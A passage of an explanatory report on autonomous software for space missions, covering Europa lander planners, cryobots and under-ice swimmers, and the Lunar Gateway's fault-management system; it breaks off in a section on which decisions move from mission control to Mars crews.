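In the baseline mission with TRACE, every sample contained a biosignature. The lander collected six samples and returned 7,167 megabits of data, which would take about 40 hours to send at the simulated rate of 50 kilobits per second. The lander stopped its other work after 79.5 percent of the mission, with 34.2 percent of its battery left, and used the rest to transmit.

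Sending data used 47.7 percent of the energy, listening for commands 18.8 percent and heating 13.9 percent. Russino and colleagues' planner always pairs taking a sample with transmitting its results, partly because they expect digging and sampling to use most of the energy. If communication uses two-thirds of the energy, choosing what to send may matter more than choosing where to dig.

When none of the samples contained a biosignature, the lander had little data to send and collected all nine. It collected only two or three when the battery was low or the radio slowed down.

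The lander also collected fewer samples in the two missions where people on Earth intervened. Wagner and colleagues conclude that operators should rarely override the software. The evidence for that is thin, because the simulation measured only how much the lander collected and returned, not whether people chose better sites. Still, operators would have to weigh the samples lost by intervening against the value of their judgment.

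Each 30-day mission took more than 24 hours to simulate, so the team could not vary every condition systematically. The 12 missions still exposed faults in both programs. A task that ran long could make the lander late for a scheduled command from Earth. TRACE, which does not look ahead, sometimes produced a large batch of data just before the final transmission and then lacked the energy to send it.

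MEXEC once began its final transmission too early because its energy estimate was too cautious. Charge remained after it had sent everything, so it went back to collecting data, although nobody had written a rule for that. This flexibility also made MEXEC harder to trust, because the team could not always tell why it chose an action or how changing one utility would affect the whole mission. TRACE's flowcharts are easier to follow, and engineers can use a program called a model checker to test whether a flowchart could get stuck or break a mission requirement.

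### Slow processors

Perseverance's processor performs 200 to 300 million instructions per second, and its planner can use only part of that. A 2016 laptop chip performs more than 300 billion. Russino and colleagues estimate that the planner runs several thousand times slower on the rover than it would on a typical laptop. If it were 3,600 times slower, a one-second search on a laptop would take an hour on the rover.

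The number of possible plans grows quickly as a lander's choices increase. A lander could collect nine samples in 362,880 orders, and choosing whether to send full or compressed data for each sample would raise the number of plans to about 186 million. The task tree and the energy limit rule out many of these, and the planner stops after examining a set number.

The team did not use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical method for decisions with uncertain outcomes, also because of the processor's limited speed. Such methods usually work out the best action for every possible situation, which takes too much computation for a lander that has to keep revising its predictions. MEXEC instead makes one plan from its best estimates and replaces it when they prove wrong. It can therefore choose a plan that is excellent if the estimates are right but fails if digging uses slightly more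 energy than expected.

Wagner and colleagues did not limit their software to what a flight processor could handle, so the prototype's success does not show that the same software could run on a Europa lander. The lander would probably have a faster computer than Perseverance, though, and another part of the project worked on suitable hardware.

### Tests on an Alaskan glacier

In the summer of 2022, the team took a prototype lander with a robotic arm to the Matanuska Glacier in Alaska. The software chose a site from camera images, then controlled a drill to dig and a scoop to collect ice. In a complete demonstration, the lander dug 10 centimeters down and collected 100 grams of ice from below the surface. The team used TRACE in 58 sampling tests on the glacier.

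Engineers had prepared TRACE for several digging problems, including a stuck drill, loose material sliding back into the trench and progress that was too slow (JPL, 2022). The software could also abandon the work if it used too much energy or if the contact window was about to close. Wagner and colleagues report that the lander responded to unexpected events during the field test, but the number of tests alone does not show how often it recovered without help.

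The glacier was a good test of the arm, the cameras and the order of steps. But it was easier to dig than Europa, where the surface is at about −173 °C and the ice is much harder. The lander also had Earth's gravity to hold it down, and people were close enough to repair it.

MEXEC, the planner that weighs one sample against another, has been demonstrated only in simulation. The glacier tests used a simpler flowchart program, which worked with real ice.

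### Two test beds

NASA has developed two test beds that let researchers try their own autonomy software without building a lander. The Ocean World Lander Autonomy Testbed (OWLAT) is a physical lander with an arm and sampling tools that reproduces the effects of low gravity. OceanWATERS is a computer simulation of a lander on Europa, including the shape of the terrain and how the surface responds to digging.

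Low gravity matters because a lander that pushes down on the ice also pushes itself up. A 400-kilogram lander would weigh about 520 newtons on Europa but only about 45 on Saturn's moon Enceladus. On Enceladus, a drill pressing down with 50 newtons could lift the lander off the ground unless something held it in place. Testing the software only on a glacier might not expose it to this problem.

Other research teams have worked on individual parts of the job. Wagner and colleagues describe work by Touma's team on MONSID, a program that estimates the health of the lander's equipment and passes the result to the software that chooses the lander's actions. McMahon's team developed a map of scientific value that helps a planner choose where to sample. The team's simulation assumed these values were already known, whereas JPL's prototype calculates them from its simulated instruments.

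Such test beds help engineers compare programs under the same conditions and repeat a failure until they understand it. But the terrain in OceanWATERS relies on scientists' uncertain knowledge of Europa, so a program could do well in the simulation because its designers and the simulation's designers made the same wrong guess about the ice.

### More time on Enceladus

Enceladus has an ocean beneath its ice and sprays water from it into space through cracks near the south pole. Some of the spray falls back as snow, so a lander could collect material from the ocean without digging deep. The radiation is also much weaker than on Europa.

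APL, the laboratory building Dragonfly, designed a mission called Orbilander. A single spacecraft would orbit Enceladus for about a year and a half, then land and work for about two years on nuclear power. The orbital phase would give people time to study the surface and select a landing site.

Like Dragonfly, Orbilander would have to control its own landing. After that, it would need less autonomy than the Europa lander. If its team could respond once a day, they would have about 730 chances to do so in two years. Scientists could study one result for a week before choosing the next measurement.

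ESA is planning to launch an orbiter and a lander to Enceladus in the early 2040s. If the lander ran on batteries, it would probably last days or weeks. If it lasted two weeks and its team could respond once a day, they would have 14 chances to respond, so the lander's software would need to handle failed samples and energy shortages itself, much as the Europa prototype does. Orbilander would face a longer signal delay than a Europa lander but need less autonomy on the surface, because its power supply would last long enough for it to wait for instructions from Earth.

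A vehicle that entered one of the cracks would need much more autonomy. JPL developed a snake-like robot called EELS (Exobiology Extant Life Surveyor) to enter them. The first large version was about 4 meters long and weighed about 100 kilograms. Its segments had rotating screw threads that gripped the ground and pushed the robot forward.

The team tested EELS on sand, snow and ice, including on the Athabasca Glacier in Canada. Its screws moved it over several kinds of surface, and its software used cameras and lidar to map its surroundings and plan a path. The tests did not reproduce the conditions in a crack on Enceladus, where the robot would have to brace itself against the walls while water vapor rushed past. Operators on Earth could not help it recover from a slip, because it might fall long before they knew about it. Other designs would melt through the ice to reach an ocean.

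### Why the Europa lander lost its place

Every ten years, a committee of the US National Academies recommends which planetary missions NASA should pursue. Its survey for 2023–2032, *Origins, Worlds, and Life*, put a Uranus orbiter and probe first among new large missions and the Enceladus Orbilander second. It did not recommend the Europa lander.

Orbilander's advantages at Enceladus probably explain much of that choice. Both missions would look for life, but Orbilander could sample fresh ocean material from orbit and on the ground, and its scientists would have years to follow up a puzzling result. The Europa lander would have weeks to examine a few spots on a surface that nobody had seen up close. Europa Clipper's results might also change where scientists want to land, which was a reason to wait for them.

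Wagner and colleagues count the same survey among several reports that identify a need for more autonomy in space exploration, but that need did not make the Europa lander more attractive. A committee can support the technology without choosing the mission that depends on it most. Mission planners can reduce that dependence by choosing a destination where the spacecraft can survive longer.

Without a mission, engineers also lose their best chance to show that the software can be trusted. Planners have controlled most of the activities on only a few spacecraft. The Remote Agent controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 for a total of about 48 hours in 1999, and later planners ran Earth satellites for much longer. Russino and colleagues note that MEXEC has flown in a limited role on the small satellite ASTERIA. None of these spacecraft had to dig into unknown ice while its battery drained.

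Other missions could still use the prototype, which Wagner and colleagues built from replaceable and reusable parts. Flexible execution would help almost any lander whose tasks take an unpredictable amount of time. A long-lived lander could try the planner for a few days at a time while people were still able to take over. This could give the software a track record before a short-lived lander had to depend on it.

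## Probes that melt through ice into an ocean

The Europa lander would dig only about 10 centimeters, far short of the ocean. Engineers have proposed reaching it with a cryobot, a cylindrical probe that melts the ice beneath it and sinks while the meltwater flows around it and refreezes above. Once through the ice, the cryobot could release small robots to swim in the ocean. NASA has funded research on cryobots but has not committed to a mission.

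The descent would probably take years, so people on Earth could make many of the decisions as long as the link through the ice survived. A swimmer's battery would last about two hours, which leaves time for at most one reply from Earth.

### Thick ice and a lot of heat

For decades, estimates of Europa's ice thickness ranged from less than a kilometer to tens of kilometers. NASA's Juno spacecraft flew past in September 2022 and used a microwave instrument to measure the ice's temperature at several depths. NASA JPL's *NASA's Juno Measures Thickness of Europa's Ice Shell* (2026) gives an average thickness of about 29 kilometers in the region Juno observed. *Europa's ice thickness and subsurface structure characterized by the Juno microwave radiometer* (2026) gives an uncertainty of 10 kilometers. A layer of warmer, slowly churning ice underneath would add to the total.

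A cryobot might find pockets of water on its way to the ocean, but these may not contain ocean water. Williams (2026), in *Europa's Interior Ocean Could be Harder to Reach Than We Thought*, describes simulations in which water rising through narrow cracks froze within hours, so any shallow pockets may hold melted shell ice instead.

*Drilling deep in South Pole Ice* (2014) gives the power needed to melt a path downward:

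P = πr²vρ(H + cΔT)

Here r is the probe's radius, v is its speed, and ρ is the density of the ice. H is the heat needed to melt a kilogram of ice, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of ice by one degree, and ΔT is how many degrees the ice is below its melting point.

JPL's cryobot concept, PRIME, is about 25 centimeters wide and produces about 10 kilowatts of heat. Warming a kilogram of ice from −173 °C to its melting point takes roughly 260 kilojoules, and melting it takes another 334. Each meter of the hole contains about 45 kilograms of ice, so warming and melting it takes about 27 megajoules. If all the heat went into the ice below, the probe would sink 1.3 meters an hour and cover 29 kilometers in two and a half years.

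Much of the probe's heat escapes sideways instead of melting the ice below. NASA JPL estimates that in the coldest ice, 80 to 90 percent of the heat goes into keeping the water around the probe from refreezing. If losses stayed that high all the way down, the descent would take 12 to 25 years. But the ice gets warmer with depth, and *PRIME* (2022) predicts a descent of two to six years, depending on the ice's thickness.

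Other designs descend at very different speeds. *Modeling of Cryobot Melting Rates in Cryogenic Ice* compares a probe that only conducts heat into the ice with one that also sprays hot water from its nose. JPL has studied a probe that stays frozen in its hole most of the time. About every ten minutes, a burst of heat frees its sides and it drops several centimeters into the water it has melted below. Stone Aerospace, a robotics company in Texas, has estimated how a probe powered by a small nuclear reactor could perform.

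| Design | Predicted speed | Time for 29 km at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Conducted heat only | 9 cm an hour | 37 years |
| Hot-water jets | 50 cm an hour | 6.6 years |
| JPL's pulsed probe, 4 kilowatts | 7 km a year | 4 years |
| Stone Aerospace, with a reactor | 24 km in 300 days | 1 year |

These estimates rest on different assumptions about the ice, so comparing them isn't a reliable way to rank the designs. JPL has good reason to be interested in a smaller heat source, because the plutonium for a ten-kilowatt one would take more than 12 years to produce at the planned American rate of 1.5 kilograms a year.

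### Getting a message out

In *SWIM*, Schaler, Ansari and colleagues studied a swarm of about 50 swimming robots that a cryobot would release. The robots would send data to the cryobot by ultrasound, because radio waves fade quickly in salt water. The team expects this link to carry about 10,000 bits per second over more than 100 meters. The cryobot would then send the data up a cable to a lander on the surface at 1,000 bits per second. If the cable broke, a backup radio and acoustic system could carry 100 bits per second. The lander would transmit the data to Earth directly or through an orbiter.

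A swimmer that transmitted at full rate for two hours would send 72 million bits. Relaying them up the cable would take 20 hours, or more than eight days over the backup link. Without an orbiter, the data might then have to wait 42 hours for Earth to rise above Europa's horizon. The signal would take another 33 to 54 minutes to reach Earth.

With 50 such swimmers, the cable transfer alone would take about 42 days. PRIME's designers plan about 30 days of work in the ocean, a limit set by data volume. The cryobot would therefore have to compress or discard much of what the swimmers measured. People could set the priorities beforehand, but they could not review all the data before the cryobot reduced it.

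The cryobot has to carry its cable and unwind it on the way down, because the water refreezes behind the probe and locks the cable in place. Any movement of the ice then pulls on the cable. Researchers tested this by sliding blocks of ice past one another with a fiber-optic cable running through them. NASA describes tests at −173 to −13 °C, with some movements slow and others as sudden as an icequake. The signal weakened but continued, according to Universe Today's *If We're Going to Get Under the Ice on Europa*. This is encouraging, but the laboratory tests were much shorter than a descent of several years, and a 29-kilometer cable might cross many faults.

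As a backup, the cryobot could leave radio relays, or "pucks," frozen in the ice behind it. Each would store a message and pass it to the next. Cwik writes in *Key tech needs accessing icy moon oceans* that the data rate depends on the ice's temperature, which affects how much of the signal the ice absorbs. A NASA concept called Tunnelbot would place repeaters at depths of 5, 10 and 15 kilometers and connect them with fiber, according to Universe Today's *A Nuclear-Powered Tunneling Robot that Could Search for Life on Europa*. If the fiber broke, the repeaters could send the signal across the gap by radio.

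A chain of relays also has more parts that can fail, and the cryobot cannot climb back up to replace one. If five pucks each had a 95 percent chance of lasting the mission, the chance of all five lasting would be only about 77 percent. Designers could place the pucks close enough together for a signal to skip a failed one, but the cryobot would have to carry more of them.

### Decisions on the way down

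The farther ahead the cryobot can detect obstacles, the fewer steering decisions it must make on its own. Without an orbiter, a reply from Earth could take about 50 hours, including 42 hours with Earth below the horizon and six hours of planning. At 1.3 meters an hour, the probe would sink about 65 meters while it waited. People could plan a route around a large rock if the probe's radar or sonar detected it 100 meters below, but onboard software would have to choose the route if the rock was first detected at 20 meters.

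A cryobot can turn by heating one side more than the other or by aiming water jets sideways. NASA's *Digging Deeper to Find Life on Ocean Worlds* lists large rocks, empty spaces and pockets of water as obstacles it may have to avoid. Salt is usually a less serious obstacle, because jets and mechanical cutters have cleared even solid blocks of it in tests.

Dust and gravel can stop a probe more gradually by collecting in the meltwater under its nose and insulating the ice from the heat. Stone Aerospace's engineers found a remedy while testing a probe's steering in an Alaskan glacier. When they cut a pocket to one side with a water jet, the sediment fell into it. Software could monitor the descent rate and cut a pocket when it dropped, but it would also have to work out whether sediment was the cause, because a probe whose sides were freezing to the ice would slow down too and would need more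 heat along its body.

A stuck probe can also overheat, because nobody can switch off its radioactive heat source. If none of the 10 kilowatts of heat escaped, a 400-kilogram probe made mostly of metal would warm by about 2 °C a minute. Ice and water would normally carry the heat away, but a failed pump could leave parts of the probe too hot within minutes. The probe has to redirect heat or start a backup pump by itself, after which people can spend days deciding how to free it.

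The cryobot may also have to decide quickly whether to take a sample. It would analyze meltwater during the descent, and at 1.3 meters an hour it would pass through a 10-centimeter layer in less than five minutes. Data on an unusual layer would reach Earth long after the probe had left it, when the ice above was already refreezing. Collecting at fixed depths would require no judgment but could miss thin layers. Scientists could instead program the probe to take an extra sample when salt or organic material suddenly rises past a set threshold.

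A probe would need to react fastest when it broke through into the ocean. Sonar might detect open water hours ahead, giving people on Earth time to approve the approach, but a heavy probe could start to sink as soon as the ice under it gave way. PRIME would anchor itself in the ice and push only its front end into the ocean, while Tunnelbot would hang from a float on its cable. Either system would have to work without waiting for commands from Earth. The software would also need to distinguish the ocean from a pocket of meltwater, or the probe might anchor kilometers above the ocean.

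### Swimming out and back

An anchored cryobot would keep warming the water around it. Schaler and colleagues calculated that a swimmer would have to travel at least 1 to 10 meters, depending on the current, to reach water unaffected by the heat. They plan for trips of 5 to 100 meters, and the cryobot could direct the swimmers by ultrasound.

The same signals can help a swimmer find its position. If the swimmer and the cryobot have synchronized clocks, the distance between them is

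d = s(t₂ − t₁)

where s is the speed of sound in the water, t₁ is when the signal leaves and t₂ is when it arrives. At about 1,500 meters per second, sound takes 0.067 seconds to travel 100 meters. A clock error of a thousandth of a second shifts the answer by 1.5 meters. One distance places the swimmer somewhere on a sphere around the cryobot, and a pressure sensor narrows that to a circle. Signals from other swimmers at known positions can narrow it to a point.

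A swimmer may lose contact altogether if a ridge of ice blocks its acoustic signal or a current carries it out of range. It then has to estimate its own movement, but a steady current is hard to detect because it produces no acceleration for the swimmer's sensors to measure. A current of 5 centimeters per second would carry the swimmer 90 meters in half an hour.

The swimmer also has to turn back while it has enough power to return. If it travels out with a current and back against it, the latest time to turn is

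t = b(s − u)/2s

Here b is how long the battery lasts, s is now the swimmer's speed through the water and u is the speed of the current. In still water, a hypothetical swimmer with a two-hour battery and a speed of 20 centimeters per second could travel for up to an hour before turning back. With a current of 10 centimeters per second behind it on the way out, it would have to turn back after 30 minutes. If it set out against that current, it could travel for 90 minutes before turning back. A real swimmer would also need a battery reserve, since nobody has measured the currents under Europa's ice.

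A swimmer has to decide onboard when to turn back, but a mistake would do limited damage. The swimmer only has to return to within range of the cryobot, and the design treats individual swimmers as expendable. If one were lost, its unsent measurements would be lost too.

About 40 researchers met in February 2023 to review cryobots. They listed autonomy among the technologies that needed more work but, according to NASA's account, did not consider it a major risk. Schaler and colleagues, by contrast, call robust sensing and autonomy the largest hurdles for swarms of tiny robots. Both judgments make sense, because a swimming robot that is out of range can't wait for advice as a cryobot with a working cable usually can.

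### What has worked without a cable

Most tests of this equipment have kept some connection to people:

| Vehicle | Depth or distance | Connection during the test |
|---|---|---|
| VALKYRIE, 2014 | 31 meters into an Alaskan glacier | Optical fiber to the surface |
| SWIM prototypes, by 2024 | Laps of a swimming pool | Fishing line, as a precaution |
| IceNode, March 2024 | About 100 meters below Arctic sea ice | Tether |
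| Antarctic float, reported in 2025 | More than 300 km in two and a half years | None while under the ice |

Stone Aerospace's VALKYRIE cryobot melted through ice with 5 kilowatts of laser light delivered through an optical fiber (Space.com, *Tunneling Cryobot Robot May Explore Icy Moons*). Engineers returned to Alaska's Matanuska Glacier in 2015 and set up a control station there (Stone Aerospace field notes, *Matanuska Glacier, Alaska*). The tests showed that a cryobot could steer with side jets, but not that it could do so without people or outside power. A later probe, THOR, ran in a tank for 72 hours at an average of 37 kilowatts, using a substitute for a nuclear heat source (Guerrero, Stone and colleagues, 2022, *Project THOR*).

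Germany's IceMole steers with uneven heating and a screw that pulls it into the ice, and it can also travel upward, according to *Modeling and simulation of heat source trajectories through phase-change materials* (2019). It located itself and maneuvered in several field tests. After a 2017 run on an Italian glacier, its developers were still working on software to combine the sensor readings, choose a path and steer (*Optimization Strategies for Real-Time Control of an Autonomous Melting Probe*, 2018). Another German project, TRIPLE, aims to combine a melting probe with a small autonomous submarine that returns to it.

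Machines can melt into ice without supervision at shallow depths. In the summer of 2026, a machine built for a neutrino observatory in Greenland melted slots 165 centimeters deep, at 59 to 70 centimeters an hour. The machine is not a cryobot. *The Radio Neutrino Observatory in Greenland (RNO-G)* (2026) reports that its rail system once jammed in a gap in an extension beam. People were nearby to deal with it, but a cryobot would have to free itself or wait for instructions.

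JPL's SWIM prototypes came closer to working alone. The version used in most of the pool tests was 42 centimeters long, more than three times the planned size, according to *Icy Ocean World Explorers for Future Astrobiology Missions* (2024). It corrected its course and swam a back-and-forth search pattern without direct control. The team tested the larger swarm only in a computer simulation. In Alaska, they tested the swimmers' ocean sensor separately by lowering it into the ice in a capsule (*NASA's SWIM Robot on Glacial Ice in Alaska*, 2024).

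IceNode, another JPL robot, has no propulsion. It is meant to ride currents beneath an Antarctic ice shelf, drop a weight and rise until its three legs grip the ice above. NASA JPL's *Arctic Test for JPL's IceNode Prototype* (2024) describes its first polar test, in which the robot descended on a tether. On a full mission, it would measure melting for up to a year without communicating, then drift into open water and send its data by satellite.

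A float has already spent eight months under the ice shelves of East Antarctica and then surfaced with its data, as Gillard (2025) reports in *After drifting 8 months under Antarctic glaciers, this robot detected a signal*. Its success shows that a simple vehicle can keep measuring during months without contact if it eventually drifts back into contact. Europa has no open sea where a lost swimmer could surface, so it would have to find its way back to the cryobot.

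## The Lunar Gateway and other habitats left without a crew

NASA wanted the Lunar Gateway, a small space station it planned to put in orbit around the Moon, to run for three weeks at a time without help from Earth. Signal delay cannot explain this requirement, because a signal from Earth would have reached the station in little more than a second. A swimming robot lost under Europa's ice, by contrast, would have to look after itself because nobody could contact it.

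### Gateway's status after 2026

On March 24, 2026, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman announced that the agency would pause Gateway indefinitely and focus on a base on the lunar surface, according to The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026).

Gateway's first two modules were to launch joined together. One was the Habitation and Logistics Outpost (HALO), where astronauts would have worked. In April, NASA ordered its builder, Northrop Grumman, to stop work. By then the contract had grown to $1.9 billion, and the company was dealing with corrosion throughout the module's main structure. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) estimates that Gateway would not have been working until at least 2032. As of April, NASA was still considering whether HALO could serve on the Moon's surface. NASA will use the other module,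 which supplies power and propulsion, to demonstrate nuclear-electric propulsion, according to Berger's *NASA halts Northrop Grumman's work on Lunar Gateway's HALO module*.

These plans cover hardware but leave open the future of the control software, which engineers were still extending when the pause came. *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* (Ohi, Aaseng and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop that began the day before Isaacman's announcement, describes how the station would respond to an unexpected loss of contact with Earth. A Moon base may need similar software. NASA eventually wants to send a crew every six months, so an early base could stand empty between visits.

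### Why a nearby station needed autonomy

Gateway would have spent most of its life without a crew. In *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, Badger, Strawser and Claunch expected it to be empty for 11 months a year, and sometimes for up to three years.

NASA also planned to limit its own contact with the empty station. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, 2018) gives a figure of eight hours a week, which would have made operations resemble those of a distant robotic probe. If the eight hours came in one block, controllers would not learn of a fault that occurred just after contact ended until the next contact, 160 hours later. Signal travel would account for about three seconds of the loop time, and nearly all the rest would be W, the wait for contact, which would result from NASA's own limit.

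NASA wanted Gateway to be autonomous partly to cut costs. Anderson, Fuller and Olansen (2023), in *Gateway at the Crossroads of Sustainable Lunar Exploration*, describe software meant to reduce the hours that ground staff spend controlling the station, but they trace the autonomy requirements mainly to preparation for Mars. NASA wanted to practice near home for a mission that would lose contact with Earth for weeks, so it gave Gateway enough data storage for a 21-day outage, about the length of a long solar conjunction.

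The control software had the same target. According to *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration* (Anderson and Badger, 2024), its final version would "support nominal operations for up to 21 days without ground support," even if equipment failed. The version at launch would have kept the station safe, with only as much scheduling as that required, and engineers would have added more later. The station needed regular navigation updates from Earth to maintain its orbit, and onboard navigation was only a possible upgrade.

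Some functions would have needed automation even with constant contact. Refueling the station would take days for one kind of propellant and weeks for another, and a fault detected in one module might require an immediate response in the next. NASA also requires crewed spacecraft to be able to perform, without help from Earth, any function whose loss would be catastrophic. These factors justify fast, automatic protective responses, but NASA set the goal of three weeks of independent planning for the sake of later missions.

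### Layers of control

Several companies and space agencies were to supply Gateway's modules, each with its own control software. Above that software, NASA put a program called the Vehicle System Manager (VSM), which coordinates the modules but leaves direct control of the equipment to their own software. Each layer handles the faults it can and passes the rest upward.

| Layer | Covers | Example of a decision |
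|---|---|---|
| Vehicle System Manager | Whole station | Pause a docking; revise the station's schedule |
| Module manager | One module, such as the habitat | Turn off a faulty experiment |
| Subsystem software | Power, life support or another system | Reset a circuit |

Badger and colleagues give the example of a tripped circuit that cuts power to the instrument that checks the cabin air. The power software detects the trip. The life-support software detects only that the instrument has stopped sending data, which could mean that it has broken or lost power. Both programs report to the habitat's manager, which puts life support on standby while the power software resets the circuit. If a faulty experiment caused the overload, the circuit trips again, and the manager turns off the experiment before another reset. If the trouble started in the module that generates power, the VSM takes over.

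In this design, two subsystems cannot exchange data directly. Each program can stay simpler as a result, but a message takes longer when it has to go up one branch and down another. For urgent cases such as refueling, Anderson and colleagues considered adding direct links between modules.

The station also had to share its cooling capacity among its modules. The power module had to supply the others with at least 32 kilowatts, or 24 while its electric engines were running, but the designers expected cooling to be the tighter limit most of the time. HALO had small radiators, so it would transfer some of its heat to a European module with larger ones.

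In the framework that Badger and colleagues tested, the software always analyzes data and makes plans, and operators set how much authority it has to carry out those plans. With no crew aboard and no link to Earth, it carries them out on its own. When astronauts or controllers are available, they can take over some or all of the commands.

### Losing a battery in the dark

Aaseng, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System for Autonomous Spacecraft Habitat Operations*, tested an early VSM on a simulated habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The habitat runs on two batteries during the 55 minutes it spends in the shadow of the Moon or Earth. To protect the batteries, the software may use only 30 percent of each one's capacity, or 1.13 kilowatt-hours. Together they supply just enough energy to keep all 13 pieces of equipment running until sunlight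 returns.

Five minutes into the eclipse, a switch fails and cuts off one battery. The response has several steps:

1. The power controller detects the fault, reroutes power from the other battery and turns off the three items with the lowest priority, two fans and an air monitor.
2. Diagnostic software compares the results of many small tests. A passed test rules out some causes, and the software narrows down the rest. It then lists what has stopped working and what no longer has a backup.
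3. The power controller forecasts how much energy will be available over the next two hours and sends the forecast to the VSM.
4. The VSM searches for a schedule that fits the forecast, and another program carries it out.

The energy budget shows why the first step is not enough:

| Surviving battery | Kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|
| Usable energy when the eclipse began | 1.13 |
| Used in the first five minutes | 0.10 |
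| Left after the fault | 1.03 |
| Needed for the next 50 minutes, with three items off | 1.09 |
| Needed if the experiment rack is also off for 30 minutes | 0.99 |

The experiment rack was next on the priority list, but it contained a freezer and could stay off for no more than 30 minutes. The samples could spoil if it stayed off for the rest of the eclipse, but leaving it on would take the battery below its limit in the last few minutes of darkness. The VSM immediately turned it off for exactly 30 minutes. When the team later reconnected the lost battery, the software detected that the fault had cleared.

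Rerouting the power has to be automatic, but controllers with an open link to the Moon could write the new schedule themselves, because they would have had most of 50 minutes to do it. With eight hours of contact a week, though, a fault at a random time would have about a 95 percent chance of occurring while the link was closed.

### How far the tests went

The battery failure was one of eight scenarios, which also included failed flight computers, corrupted messages and a life-support fault. The software handled all of them. However, the team had chosen the power figures to make the problem interesting, and equipment could only be on or off. The scheduler ran on a desktop computer instead of flight hardware.

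Badger and colleagues tested the tripped circuit while a simulated Orion capsule, NASA's crew vehicle for lunar missions, was approaching to dock. The VSM paused the approach because it could not confirm that the cabin air was safe. After it turned off the faulty experiment and the air monitor recovered, it let the docking continue.

In their other test, a slow coolant leak made the cabin more humid, and the control system gradually raised the temperature to compensate. During an eclipse, the extra heating put more strain on a battery that had started to degrade. A simple alarm might miss the early stages of such a problem, so the software tracked trends in the coolant level and the battery's output. Badger and colleagues report that the software worked as expected but give no figures for how early it detected the leak.

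The software in both tests also checked the data that passed between its parts. For example, if a reading had to be between 0 and 100, a value of 130 triggered an error before another program could act on it. These checks helped the team find mistakes while assembling the system.

*Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (Aaseng, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes a later prototype that had to deal with a failed engine. The station's main engine can complete a maneuver in four minutes, while the backup engines need an hour. The software tries to clear a fault up to three times before treating it as permanent. If the main engine is lost, the longer burn disrupts the heating limits and experiments scheduled for the following hours. In one case, the planner could not both keep two experiments in the preferred order and run the first while a large antenna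 on Earth was in view. It kept the order, which people had ranked higher, and dropped a data transmission.

The prototype produced a correct plan in all seven scenarios, but each fault had a single cause that the software could identify, and the backup engines always worked. The tests are good evidence that diagnosis and planning can work together, but weak evidence that the prototype could handle faults that engineers have not modeled.

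### What people do on the International Space Station

The International Space Station depends much more on its crew and controllers. Its software responds to the fastest faults, but the station sends its sensor data to Earth, where people do nearly all the analysis. Gaps in contact typically last less than ten minutes. If a computer fails, controllers study its logs and restart it, and if that doesn't work, they ask an astronaut to replace it. The crew also has to notice toxic spills.

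Badger's study compares current systems with what an empty spacecraft at Mars would need. The table gives the time to criticality if no person steps in:

| System | Current | Needed at Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Fire suppression | Seconds | Hours |
| Response to a hull breach | Seconds | Hours |
| Communications | Minutes to hours | Days |
| Response to an electronics fault | Seconds | Months |

Software can provide some of this extra time, and better design can provide the rest. A cabin made of materials that barely burn needs less intervention to control a fire. Some hazards also become less urgent when nobody is aboard. High carbon dioxide levels would endanger a crew within hours but do little harm to equipment, so the air only has to be clean again before the astronauts return.

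### An empty ship at Mars

The spacecraft in Badger's study orbits Mars while its crew works on the surface, during a stay of about 500 days. It has to operate without contact with Earth for two to three weeks around solar conjunction. At other times, Mars blocks the signal for about an hour of every two-hour orbit. In an emergency, the crew could send commands from the surface only when the ship was within range, so the study requires every system to survive a fault for at least several hours.

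The ship has to keep controlling temperature and humidity while the crew is away, because otherwise its water could freeze or moisture could condense on its electronics. It also has to be habitable on a particular date, because the crew needs it to get home, whereas a robotic probe in safe mode only has to preserve itself while people work on a solution.

Repairs are harder to automate than schedules. People constantly supervise the robot arms outside the International Space Station, which would be very slow if each picture and correction took minutes to arrive. Badger estimated in 2018 that inspection robots would need unplanned human help every few hours of operation, and robots with hands every few days. On a dormant ship at Mars, both would have to work for weeks or months without that help.

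Gateway would have tested only part of this. NASA required robots to do the maintenance outside the station, and Canada was to supply an arm, Canadarm3, that could do some of it autonomously, according to Forecast International's *NASA Scraps Lunar Gateway . . . for Now* (2026). Engineers then found that some parts they had never intended to replace were more likely to fail than expected. Making these parts accessible to a robot would have added mass to modules that were already hard to keep within their launch limits. Inside, NASA planned only to leave room for a robot, with clear paths and markers to help it navigate. Until one arrived, a broken pump or fan would have had to wait for the next crew.

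Designers can reduce the need for robots, usually by adding mass. An installed backup pump can start by itself, whereas one spare part may serve several machines but needs someone to fit it. Every valve can have its own motor, or a robot can turn manual valves. Badger recommended studying these choices early because they affect the layout of the whole ship. Designers can also accept more risk and leave some repairs to returning astronauts in spacesuits. After a leak, for example, the ship could stay without air until they arrived, if its electronics could work in a vacuum.

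## Crewed Mars missions: which decisions move from mission control to the crew

An uncrewed ship at Mars can rely only on its software when Earth is too far away to help. On a crewed ship, mission designers can also leave decisions to the astronauts. But astronauts have little practice running a ship on their own, because mission control in Houston makes most of the operating decisions on NASA's crewed flights.

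### What mission control does now

*From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025) reports that the International Space Station is supported by more than 50 operators at consoles in the main control room and its support rooms, more than 20 specialists on call, and at least 30 engineers in a separate evaluation room. The controllers cover 22 disciplines. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 80 experts monitor a flight at any moment. Vera's controllers work in three daily shifts, though, so fewer than Vera's total may be on duty at once.

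Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center divide mission control's work into four jobs. Direct control means sending commands to the vehicle. Oversight and guidance means watching astronauts work and correcting them as they go. In decision support, specialists tell the flight director how soon a fault will do harm and what might fail next. Problem solving means finding the cause of an unexpected fault.

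NASA kept these jobs on Earth because a large ground team allowed smaller crews, simpler and lighter vehicles, and cheaper missions, according to *Autonomous Mission Operations* by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues. Moving the work onto a Mars ship would give up some of those advantages.

### How the ground's role shrinks with delay

In the Ames scheme, mission control gives up these jobs one at a time as the round-trip delay grows. The last column shows how far from Earth a ship would be if signal travel alone caused the delay.

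| Round-trip delay | What the crew must do | What the ground can still do | Distance from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.5 seconds | Work under the ground's direction | All four jobs | Space station today |
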